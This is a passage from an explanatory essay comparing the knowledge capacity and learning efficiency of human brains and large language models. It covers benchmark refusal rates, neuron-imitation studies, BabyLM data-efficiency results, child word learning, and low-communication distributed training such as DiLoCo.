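A model's score also depends on whether it guesses or refuses when it doesn't know the answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* separates wrong answers from refusals such as "I don't know" on its three hardest levels. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than refusing 98% to 99% of the time. That share was 89% to 97% for Google's small Gemma models, 11% on average for Anthropic's Claude models, and 3% to 4% for the smallest GPT-5 models.

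Some guesses are right, particularly if the model has a rough idea of the answer. Landauer corrected for this in people, but the revised test does not. Bojie Li thinks lucky or half-informed guesses explain part of the scores on level 7, where the best models get 22% to 28%.

Refusals, by contrast, can make a model appear to know less than it does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the level 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model. A change in willingness to answer seems a better explanation for the lower score than a large loss of knowledge. Stored content, measured by what a model can show, can therefore drop sharply with little change in what the weights contain.

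### Does more knowledge per connection mean a better way of learning?

According to Fortune, Hinton also suggested that GPT-4 might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do.

There is a good argument that models may hold more knowledge per connection than brains do. A network with a lot to learn and few connections has to use each connection for many facts at once, so a change that helps with one fact can damage others. It needs a learning procedure that can find changes that suit all the facts together, as backpropagation can. Nobody knows how a brain could get information as precise as the gradients that backpropagation uses. In a conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said researchers don't know how a brain finds out whether to strengthen or weaken a given connection. If the brain's learning signals are cruder, it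 may need many more connections to hold the same knowledge.

Evolution may also have had little reason to economize on connections. In lecture slides on the website of the University of Toronto, Hinton noted that people have 10¹⁴ synapses and live for 10⁹ seconds, so that synapses are "much cheaper than training cases". That is 100,000 synapses for every second of life. A brain in this position should get as much as it can out of each experience, even if it uses up a huge number of synapses in doing so. A language model has the opposite problem, with an enormous amount of text to fit into comparatively few weights. On this view, backpropagation is better at packing knowledge in, which is a narrower claim than being better at learning. (In the same slides, Hinton also urged his audience to have faith that evolution had found an efficient way to adapt the brain's features.)

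However, knowledge per connection depends on how much there was to learn as well as on the learning method. Tan and colleagues trained adapters that stored up to 3.4 bits per parameter from random strings but only about 0.0001 from addition problems. Backpropagation was the method in both cases, and the figure was tens of thousands of times lower for addition because the problems contained very little to store. A person with a billion bits in 10¹⁴ synapses stores 0.00001 bits per synapse, but a network of 100 trillion parameters would also look like a poor learner if it had read only what one person reads.

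Someone who read 240 words a minute through every waking second of 80 years and never forgot anything would take in about 40 billion bits, or 5 gigabytes, from text. This assumes six characters per word, including the space, and about one bit per character. No learning method could get more out of that much reading. The total is 40 times Landauer's figure but only a fiftieth of what a trillion-parameter model could hold. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a similar explanation on the CBMM panel where Hinton described his change of mind. He compared the internet to the coal and oil that fueled the Industrial Revolution, and said it turned out to hold far more information than any person could comprehend.

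The senses deliver far more information than text does, and people keep almost none of it, so differences in intake can't fully explain why models and people hold different amounts of knowledge. But the brain may be choosing well when it discards most of what it sees, so heavy losses aren't clear evidence that its learning method is bad.

The tests also favor the model, because they cover things that people have written down. Even among those things, models are most accurate on the facts that appear most often in text. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models named well-known places and institutions correctly 73% of the time but gave the correct founding year only 47% of the time, since most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. Models did unusually well on the founding years of journals and unusually badly on those of towns. Tests that a chatbot can also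 take don't measure what someone learns from living in a town for 40 years, such as which stairs creak, what the neighbors sound like and how to get to the station in the dark.

Much of the brain also does other work. Beniaguev (2023) notes in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, contains most of the brain's neurons. AI Impacts adds that some synapses don't seem to store information. If only one synapse in a hundred holds the kind of knowledge Landauer measured, the person has 10¹² relevant connections, the same number as the model, and the model's greatest possible lead per connection falls from 360,000 times to 3,600 times. This is a big correction, but it doesn't close the gap unless we also account for the difference in reading.

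The neuroscientist Anthony Zador raises a different problem with counting connections. In a set of slides, he argues that animals rely mainly on wiring laid down by their genes, whereas artificial networks start out blank and have to learn nearly everything. If so, genes rather than learning set many of the brain's connections, and dividing what a person has learned by the total number of connections understates how well the brain uses the ones that learning did set. Zador agrees with Hinton on one point, though, writing in the same slides that animal learning is "no better than machine learning".

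Hinton's inference could still be right. But a chatbot learns from much more text than a person does, and the tests are also made of text, so its measured knowledge per connection would be far higher even if its learning method were no better than the brain's.

### Is a parameter the same kind of thing as a synapse?

In an interview from the time of GPT-3, reproduced on downes.ca, Hinton said the brain has "about 100 trillion parameters, or synapses", using the two terms interchangeably. Parameters and synapses have fairly similar storage capacities, at a few bits each.

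They differ more in what surrounds them, because a real neuron does more than add up its weighted inputs. One way to find out how much more is to train an artificial network to imitate a single neuron.

Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex. They fed the simulation random signals for more than 200 hours of simulated time, then trained the networks to predict from the same signals, millisecond by millisecond, when the neuron would fire. They counted an imitation as good if it scored at least 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network with one hidden unit was enough for the simplest textbook model of a neuron, but the realistic neuron needed five to eight layers. Their main example had seven layers of 128 channels each and took in the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

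Most of the difficulty in imitating the neuron came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that respond much more strongly when the surrounding stretch of the neuron is already active. When the researchers removed them from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Human neurons seem to be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth tested imitated a human neuron less accurately than the corresponding rat neuron.

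The number of parameters needed to imitate a neuron depends on the type of network. The simulated rat neuron had 1,278 inputs, and the original type of network needed about 10 million parameters to imitate it, which is thousands per input. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, reached the same accuracy with far fewer, so the original result doesn't show that a synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters.

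| Network imitating the neuron | Parameters | Parameters per input |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, the original type | About 10 million | 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard network with a memory | 266,000 | 208 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron | 53,000 | 41 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 | 6 |

The ELM neuron has internal values that fade over time, much as a real neuron's voltage does, and the last version first adds up neighboring inputs, as a dendrite might. This design, which is closer to the real neuron's, needed less than a thousandth as many parameters to model the same neuron. So the first design needed 10 million parameters mainly because it was poorly suited to the job.

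Even the figure of 6 can't be used to convert between the memory capacities of brains and models, because the simulated neuron learned nothing during these experiments. The parameters describe how such a cell responds and contain no record of an animal's experience. Neurons of one type share much of that behavior.

The experiments show that a count of connections leaves out something useful. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks out of ELM neurons and asked how best to divide a fixed number of parameters among extra neurons, more complex neurons and extra connections. When the networks had to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, those with very many simple neurons and those with a few very complex ones both did badly. When the number of parameters quadrupled, the best design went from 512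 neurons with 15 internal memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. A parameter inside a neuron sometimes improved prediction more than another connection between neurons did, though the experiments didn't measure how many facts the networks stored.

Hinton's figure of 100 trillion includes only the brain's connections. The earlier ELM paper cites evidence that experience also changes parts of a neuron other than its synapses. If so, the brain has more than 100 trillion adjustable parts, and a person's knowledge is spread even more thinly than Hinton's comparison implies.

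## Who learns more from the same amount of experience?

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, the rate assumed in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), that is about 25 trillion words.

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million by age five. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives less than 100 million by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million by college age. The last row of the table shows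 the imaginary nonstop reader from the previous section.

| Person | Words taken in | V4-Pro's training text is longer by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old | 40 million | 625,000 |
| Five-year-old | 50 million | 500,000 |
| 13-year-old | 100 million | 250,000 |
| College student | 350 million | 71,000 |
| Nonstop reader, aged 80 | 6.7 billion | 3,700 |

At least one of the figures for 13-year-olds and college students is probably wrong, because getting from one to the other in six years would take about 114,000 words a day, or eight hours of reading. The ratios also depend on the model. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, and using that model would roughly halve every number in the last column.

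V4-Pro ends up knowing far more than a 13-year-old, so the child doesn't learn 250,000 times as much from each word. We can roughly compare them by dividing what each keeps by what each has read. At 2 bits per parameter, V4-Pro has room for 3.2 trillion bits, or 0.13 bits per word of training text. Someone who reads four words a second and retains Landauer's 2 bits per second keeps 0.5 bits per word, about four times as much. DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, on almost as much text. With 284 billion parameters, it has room for only 0.02 bits per word, so the person keeps about 20 times as much.

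This calculation is generous to both sides, since it treats the models as full and assumes people forget nothing after the first few days. It also penalizes the models for reading so much, since the trillionth word adds little that is new. A fairer test of learning ability would give a model about as many words as a child gets.

### A child's ration of words

Researchers from universities and companies have run such a test, the BabyLM challenge, every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small), using either the organizers' collection of text or their own. The organizers' 2025 collection had 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles. The rest came from adult conversation and a simplified Wikipedia. At first, entrants could train on the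 same text as many times as they liked. Since 2025 they have been limited to ten passes, or a total of a billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

The best-known test in the challenge, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual adults score close to 90%.

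Bazin and colleagues compared results from several years of this research. The best model, GPT-BERT, won the 2024 challenge. It learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, which is not far below an adult's score.

*Reading Without a Reader* treats the slow progress of Pythia, a family of research models, as a sign that machines need thousands of times more text than children. The larger of the paper's two Pythia models reached 81% after 300 billion tokens, or about 230 billion words.

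| Learner | Words in the training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 230 billion | 81% |

GPT-BERT matched Pythia on basic grammar after training on 1/23,000 as much text. The two models scored sentences differently, which may have helped GPT-BERT, but a model clearly doesn't need billions of words to do this well. V4-Pro must be learning something other than basic grammar from most of its training text.

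GPT-BERT's training text was less like what a child hears than its size suggests. Only a third came from the BabyLM collection, another third was educational web pages, and the rest was textbook-style writing generated by a much larger language model. About a tenth of all the text was speech addressed to children. Children also hear each sentence once, and they reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing half as many words as the Strict track allows.

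Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first one would say "is the boy who smiling is happy?" Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models hardly beat chance on such questions, and that increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

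The winners of the 2025 challenge made little progress. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Simple Diffusion, the Strict winner on language tasks, averaged 58.4. The best version of GPT-BERT, which the organizers trained under the new limits for comparison, averaged 63.0. In Strict-Small, AMLM-Hard-Decay won with 58.3, one point ahead of GPT-BERT. Some entries matched a Meta model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but all scored below it, and below people, on a set of tasks that test understanding.

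In the 2026 round, the best English BLiMP score by early May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Models do much worse on world knowledge than on grammar. In one test, EWoK, the model must pick which of two continuations makes sense in a given situation, and guessing scores 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a top Strict score of 59.54%.

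The gap is even clearer in models trained on what particular children heard. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models only on transcripts of speech from 20 English-speaking families, recorded by cameras that children aged six months to three years wore at home. The transcripts came to 2.8 million tokens, which a child might hear in two months to two years. GPT-2 got 67% on a grammar test that used only words from the recordings, and 50.1% on EWoK. Trained on the most talkative family alone, with 726,000 tokens, it got 58% on the grammar test. Training on the same amount of speech drawn from all 20 families didn't improve the grammar score, so at this scale the amount of speech seems to matter more than its variety.

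### Children speed up

Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, suggests a reason why the gap between children and models is so wide. He used checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children in the United States, Norway and Japan had marked the words their children could say. He fitted a formula in which the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to age raised to a power, κ. A κ of 1 means that every hour of listening counts the same, and a higher κ means that later hours count for more.

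The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A child's age grows 1.2-fold between 20 and 24 months. If κ were 1, the odds of saying a particular word would also grow 1.2-fold, but at the estimated values they grow 7- to 11-fold. Frank writes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

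He also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was around 1, so they got no better at learning as they went along. As children grow, their memory improves, they recognize words faster, and they can use words they know to work out new ones. Frank doubts that the order of the input explains the difference, since parents don't closely adjust their speech to a child's level and sorting the text by difficulty hasn't helped models. But the checklists record what children say rather than what they understand, so some of the children's acceleration may come from getting better at talking.

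### What comes in through the eyes

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has argued that counting words misses most of a child's experience. A calculation he popularized in 2024 assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibers, each carrying 10 bytes per second. By that age, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, which LeCun put at some 50 times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. In later talks he used about one byte per fiber per second, which lowers the total to about 10¹⁴ bytes.

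V4-Pro's 25 trillion words take up about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bytes at six characters each. By LeCun's first figure, the child has received eight times as much data as the model, and by his second, slightly less. By either figure, the child also seems to learn from a large amount of data.

But this is a count of raw input, which is a poor measure of how much someone learns. At a fixed rate per fiber, an hour of looking at a white wall delivers as many bytes as an hour at the zoo. At Landauer's 2 bits per second, someone would keep about 14 megabytes from 16,000 hours, less than a millionth of even the lower total. This estimate leaves out whatever a baby stores in learning to see.

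Blind children are a more direct test. They get no visual input and still learn to talk, though they sometimes say their first words some months late. They even learn words about seeing. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe a blind girl who used "look" to mean exploring something with her hands. Vision can't be what lets children learn a language from so few words, though blind children do have touch, hearing and people who talk to them about what they are doing.

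Adding pictures hasn't helped models much so far either. In the 2024 BabyLM round, no entry in the track for training on images and text beat the organizers' models, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). The single entry in 2025 didn't beat them either. The organizers' picture-and-text models averaged about 55 on language tasks, roughly the same as a plain GPT-2 and well below GPT-BERT. This is weak evidence against LeCun, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for watching someone pour the milk. Charpentier and colleagues also think the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

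LeCun's argument seems stronger for knowledge of the physical world than for language. A model trained only on the language a child hears does no better than chance on EWoK, but a child can also learn that milk spills by seeing it happen.

### Once, or a thousand times

People can remember something they have seen only once, as Standing's volunteers did with thousands of photographs. A single remark can also carry quite a lot of information. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate that a child gains 15.3 bits by learning which of 40,000 concepts a new word refers to. A model may need dozens of exposures to store a fact in its weights, and the experiments that filled models to capacity used a thousand exposures per fact.

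The contrast is sharpest when new information fits with what someone already knows. Few people would remember a random eight-digit number for years after hearing it once. *Learning and Long-Term Retention of Large-Scale Artificial Languages* describes an experiment in which volunteers spent ten days with a large invented vocabulary. They learned something about many of the words, but the ones they still knew three years later were those that had appeared most often.

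A person may also go over an experience many times afterward. The BabyLM organizers once gave this as a reason to allow unlimited passes over the training text, but Bazin and colleagues object that they offered no evidence for it. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* similarly criticizes child-sized models for getting language only from outside and none from the learner itself. If rehearsal accounts for much of human learning, counting only a person's external exposures makes that learning look faster than it is.

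Models can learn from one exposure too, if the information is in their context. Someone can invent a word, define it in a message to a chatbot, and immediately get a sensible sentence that uses the word.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a case where this changed the outcome of a comparison with people. In "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", not the nearer word "cabinet". Earlier researchers had found that models such as GPT-2 did worse than chance on sentences like this, while people generally did better. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions first and the models hadn't. When he gave a model with 7 billion parameters two example sentences first, it did at least as well as people. A version ten times larger did better than people on almost every type of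 sentence.

V4-Pro can take a million tokens of context, or about 770,000 words. At roughly one bit per character, that is 4.6 million bits. A person would need 53 hours to read that much text and, at Landauer's rate, would remember about 380,000 bits, a twelfth of the total. The model can access the entire text at once, but may not use every detail correctly.

A large model with the facts in its context can learn faster than a person. But what it learns this way is temporary, and putting it into the weights takes repeated training, which can also damage what the model knew before. A person's brain can both learn quickly and retain what it learns, so someone who reads about the ibex at the zoo can remember it the next day without rereading the sign.

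Models also need to read a lot of text before they can learn from examples in their context. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM entries this way but gave up because training on 100 million words had not reliably produced the ability. They cite a finding that the parts of a network responsible for it appear after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 20 to 40 times the number of words a 13-year-old has heard.

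### Evolution's contribution

Zador points out that brains inherit much of their wiring. Evolution has been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years, so one defense of the models is that their training should perhaps be compared with that history plus a childhood.

The genome limits how much of that history a baby can inherit. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can carry at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The useful amount is probably much smaller, since only around a tenth of the sequence shows signs that natural selection has preserved it. Even the full 6.2 billion bits would provide only one bit for every 16,000 synapses, so genes can set rules for wiring a brain but can't specify the strength of each connection separately.

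Counting the genome as experience narrows the gap between a person and a model. At one bit per character, a college student's 350 million words contain about 2.1 billion bits. V4-Pro's training text contains 150 trillion, about 71,000 times as many. Adding the genome raises the student's total to 8.3 billion bits and lowers the ratio to about 18,000.

Inherited bits could be far more useful than bits of text, though. Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children must be born with some knowledge of what grammars can be like, because the speech they hear would fit endless wrong ones. In the example of the smiling boy, a child born expecting rules to apply to clauses and phrases, rather than to the first or second "is", would avoid a mistake that GPT-2 still made after training on 50 million words. That expectation might take very few bits, since Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for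 everything an adult knows of English grammar is only 697. Their 12 million bits for word meanings would also fit in a fifth of one percent of the genome, although people can hardly have inherited the meanings of words for recent inventions, such as "accordion".

The information would fit, but that doesn't prove it is there. Bazin and colleagues point out that BabyLM doesn't settle the question. Today's models with no built-in grammar have not learned all of English syntax from as many words as a child hears, but other designs without it might. The head start could also be something more general than grammar, such as an interest in faces and voices, or a good learning procedure.

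### Getting more from less text

If people's advantage comes partly from how they learn, better learning procedures for models should reduce it. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that BabyLM limits the number of training words but not computation, so entrants can use more computation on each word. One way is to reuse the same layers, as Zhu and colleagues' looped models do. So far, looping has more clearly reduced the number of parameters a model needs than the amount of text. In Strict-Small, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2% on BLiMP with 12 million parameters, against 71.7% for an ordinary GPT-BERT with 31 million and 65.2% for a GPT-2 with 124 million. In the larger track, the looped model of *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) scored 76.6%, within the range of the organizers' three GPT-BERT models.

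*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* presents a new way for a network to relate words to one another. One of its Strict-Small models ranked eighth of 127 on BLiMP, with 72.3%, but its two entries ranked only 53rd and 60th overall. Its larger models also differed in size and training method from the GPT-2 they were compared with, so it is hard to tell how much the new design contributed.

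Teaching methods borrowed from childhood have been disappointing. Entrants keep trying to present easy text first, but ordering the text by hand hasn't brought consistent gains. Letting the model influence which examples come next has worked better. In 2025, entrants could also use a larger model as a teacher. The winning model wrote endings to stories and was trained on the teacher's scores. It averaged 54.4 on language tasks, well below GPT-BERT, which was trained only on existing text.

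The big developers also want their models to learn more from each token. Kimi Team gives part of the credit for K2's training to Muon, a newer method of turning gradients into weight changes that gets more out of a given amount of text. DeepSeek used Muon for V4. Neither company used it to train on less text, and V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens are more than twice K2's.

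## How do copies of a model combine what they learn during training?

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once, a method called data-parallel training. Each copy usually occupies a group of chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one. The copies work on different parts of the training text and combine their results at each step. In the standard form of this method, they end each step with the same weights that one model would have reached by going through all the text for that step itself.

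### Averaging gradients

Suppose N copies have identical weights w, and each works out the gradient on its own share of the text. If the shares are the same size, the error on all the text together is the average of the errors on the shares:

error(w) = [error₁(w) + error₂(w) + … + error_N(w)] / N

The copies exchange the gradients they computed on their N shares of the text, take the average and all make the same change to their weights. This average equals the gradient on all the text, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. A single computer processing all N shares would therefore make the same change, apart from tiny rounding differences.

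For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts an answer by multiplying its input by w. Two copies start with w = 1. Copy A has one example, with an input of 1 and a correct answer of 3. Copy B has one with an input of 2 and a correct answer of 8. If the error is half the squared difference between the answer and the prediction, the negative gradient is the input times that difference. This is 1 × (3 − 1) = 2 for copy A and 2 × (8 − 2) = 12 for copy B, so the average is 7. At a learning rate of 0.1, both copies add 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 to w, which becomes 1.7.

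A single computer with both examples would use the average error, ¼[(3 − w)² + (8 − 2w)²]. The negative gradient of this error is (19 − 5w)/2, which is also 7 when w = 1, so the computer would move w to 1.7 as well.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how data centers can divide a batch, the text a model processes between two updates, in proportion to their computing power. If the shares differ in size, larger ones need more weight in the average.

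A synchronized step with a thousand copies therefore produces the same weights as a step by one model on a batch a thousand times as large. We can describe it either as a thousand copies sharing what they learn or as one model spread over a thousand groups of chips.

### The price of staying in step

This exactness depends on every copy having the same weights at every step, so they all have to wait for the slowest. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 16,384 chips. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours.

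The copies also have to exchange a great deal of data. They usually pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, with each copy adding its own numbers, and then pass the totals around again, so each copy sends about twice the size of the gradient. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 16-bit numbers, that is about 40 gigabytes per step. A home connection that uploads 300 million bits per second would need 18 minutes to send it. In a data center, where cables carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes per second, a whole step can take less than a second.

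The exact method can work over long distances if the connection is fast enough. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested a similar approach on a 340-billion-parameter model using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

### Letting the copies train alone for a while

Copies can exchange far less data if each takes many training steps on its own before they combine their weights. In 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced a method of this kind, called federated averaging, for training on data that stays on people's phones. A server sends out the current weights, each phone trains on its own data and sends back its new weights, and the server averages them and starts another round.

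If the copies take more than one step before averaging their weights, the result is no longer exact, because after the first step they compute their gradients at different weights. In the example above, one separate step takes copy A to 1.2 and copy B to 2.2, and their average is still 1.7. After a second separate step, copy A is at 1.38 and copy B is at 2.92, with an average of 2.15. If they had synchronized after the first step, the second would have taken both to 2.225.

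The difference grows if the copies keep training separately. Copy A would settle at w = 3 and copy B at w = 4, where each gets its own example exactly right. Their average is 3.5, but the best single value for both examples is 3.8, because copy B's error rises four times as steeply as copy A's when w moves away from its best value. Plain averaging gives both copies equal weight, and the average error is 0.31 at 3.5, compared with 0.20 at 3.8.

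Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to language models. Each copy starts a round with the same weights and trains alone, typically for 500 steps. It then subtracts the weights it started with from the ones it has now, and the copies average these differences:

new shared weights = old shared weights + α × average difference

This is federated averaging if α is 1, and data-parallel training if each copy takes only one plain gradient step per round. DiLoCo replaces the simple addition with an "outer update", which keeps a running record of the average differences from earlier rounds and moves further in directions where successive rounds agree. This technique is called momentum. Plain averaging did noticeably worse in the DiLoCo paper's tests.

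"DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters that had already trained for 24,000 steps. The table gives the model's perplexity after another 64,000 steps, except in the last row, which used eight times as many. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better.

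| Further training | Text used | Time taken | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times the batch, averaged at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight DiLoCo copies, combined every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The training runs in the last three rows used the same amount of text, and the single copy that worked through it in sequence learned the most. Pooling took one eighth of the time, but the copies learned slightly less from each page.

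Combining the copies every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The copies could also read different kinds of text, which is close to what Hinton describes. Douillard and colleagues sorted the training text into eight clusters of similar material and gave one to each copy. These copies learned more slowly at first than copies given random selections of text, but the final models were about equally good.

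### Does drift get worse in larger models?

DiLoCo reached lower perplexity than data-parallel training in that experiment, which is odd because drift should raise perplexity. The larger batch may have needed different settings, and the outer update may help for reasons unrelated to pooling. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) looked into this by tuning both methods separately for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion. Each model saw the same total amount of text however many copies shared it, and the copies combined every 30 steps.

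The table shows how DiLoCo changed the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A plus sign means DiLoCo did worse than data-parallel training.

| Parameters | Loss, data-parallel | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
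| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

DiLoCo outperformed data-parallel training even with a single copy, when there were no other copies' updates to combine, so part of its benefit comes from the outer update's momentum. Adding copies increased the loss at nearly every model size, as expected if the copies drift apart, but the increase was much smaller in larger models. Douillard and colleagues had suggested that averaging weights causes less interference in larger models.

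The penalty for four copies seems to have stopped shrinking, though. It was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The two largest models used predicted settings rather than tuned ones, which may have made their results slightly worse.

These differences are small. Charles and colleagues found that under data-parallel training, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.095. A 0.29% increase in loss is therefore equivalent to using a model about 3% smaller and training it on 3% less text. The 3.9% increase for eight copies of the smallest model is equivalent to reducing both model size and training text by about a third.

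In exchange, the copies of the larger models sent over 100 times less data. Combining every 30 steps accounts for a factor of 30. Most of the rest comes from using larger batches, which reduces the total number of steps. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches better than data-parallel training does. In a simulation of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, distant sites needed a connection of 126.5 billion bits per second to spend half their time computing if they synchronized at every step, but 2 billion if they combined every 100 steps.

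### Runs across distant sites

Several groups have since trained models this way over long distances. The traffic figures in the table measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Parameters | Spread over | Reduction in traffic | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 copies at a time, on the internet | Each update 146 times smaller, and sent every 30 steps | Similar scores, but no controlled comparison |
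| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo (April 2026) | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | About 240 times less bandwidth, in a simulation with 8 data centers | 64.1% against 64.4% on average, in tests of related models |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' computers | Signals between parts of the model about 100 times smaller | Loss slightly higher than in a data center |

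The Covenant-72B training run was open to anyone with at least eight powerful NVIDIA chips, and at least 70 participants contributed. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each copy trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so it was computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with 10 billion parameters and up to 14 participants, needed over eight minutes for each exchange.

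The copies kept their messages small by sending only the largest changes to their weights. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes from each block, with 2 bits for each change's size and 12 for its position. That comes to 896 bits per block, instead of the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each. Each copy added what it had left out to its next update, so small changes that kept going in the same direction added up and were eventually sent. The messages averaged about 0.22 bits per parameter, less than the one bit per connection in Hinton's figures.

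Pooling updates from strangers also required checks. A validating program tested whether each update improved the model's predictions, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. If it didn't help more on the assigned text, the participant might have copied someone else's work. The system also rescaled the updates so that no single participant could dominate the average.

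The finished model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters. It scored higher than K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a data center, on three of seven tests and lower on the other four. K2 trained on different text, and about a quarter more of it, so comparing the scores doesn't show how much pooling over the internet lowered Covenant-72B's performance. Covenant-72B is less than a twentieth the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

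Google's comparison is better controlled. In its Decoupled DiLoCo system, the copies exchange one of 24 fragments of the weights at each step, and a central program combines the updates that have arrived without waiting for the rest. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that this trained a 12-billion-parameter model more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have over the same connections. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), compares the system with data-parallel training, using a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Without hardware failures, the average score on text was 69.8 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 70.1 with data-parallel training.

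The same paper simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. With eight independent copies, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work. With data-parallel training, they spent 58% if training could continue on the remaining chips after a failure and 27% if it couldn't, though the scores barely changed.

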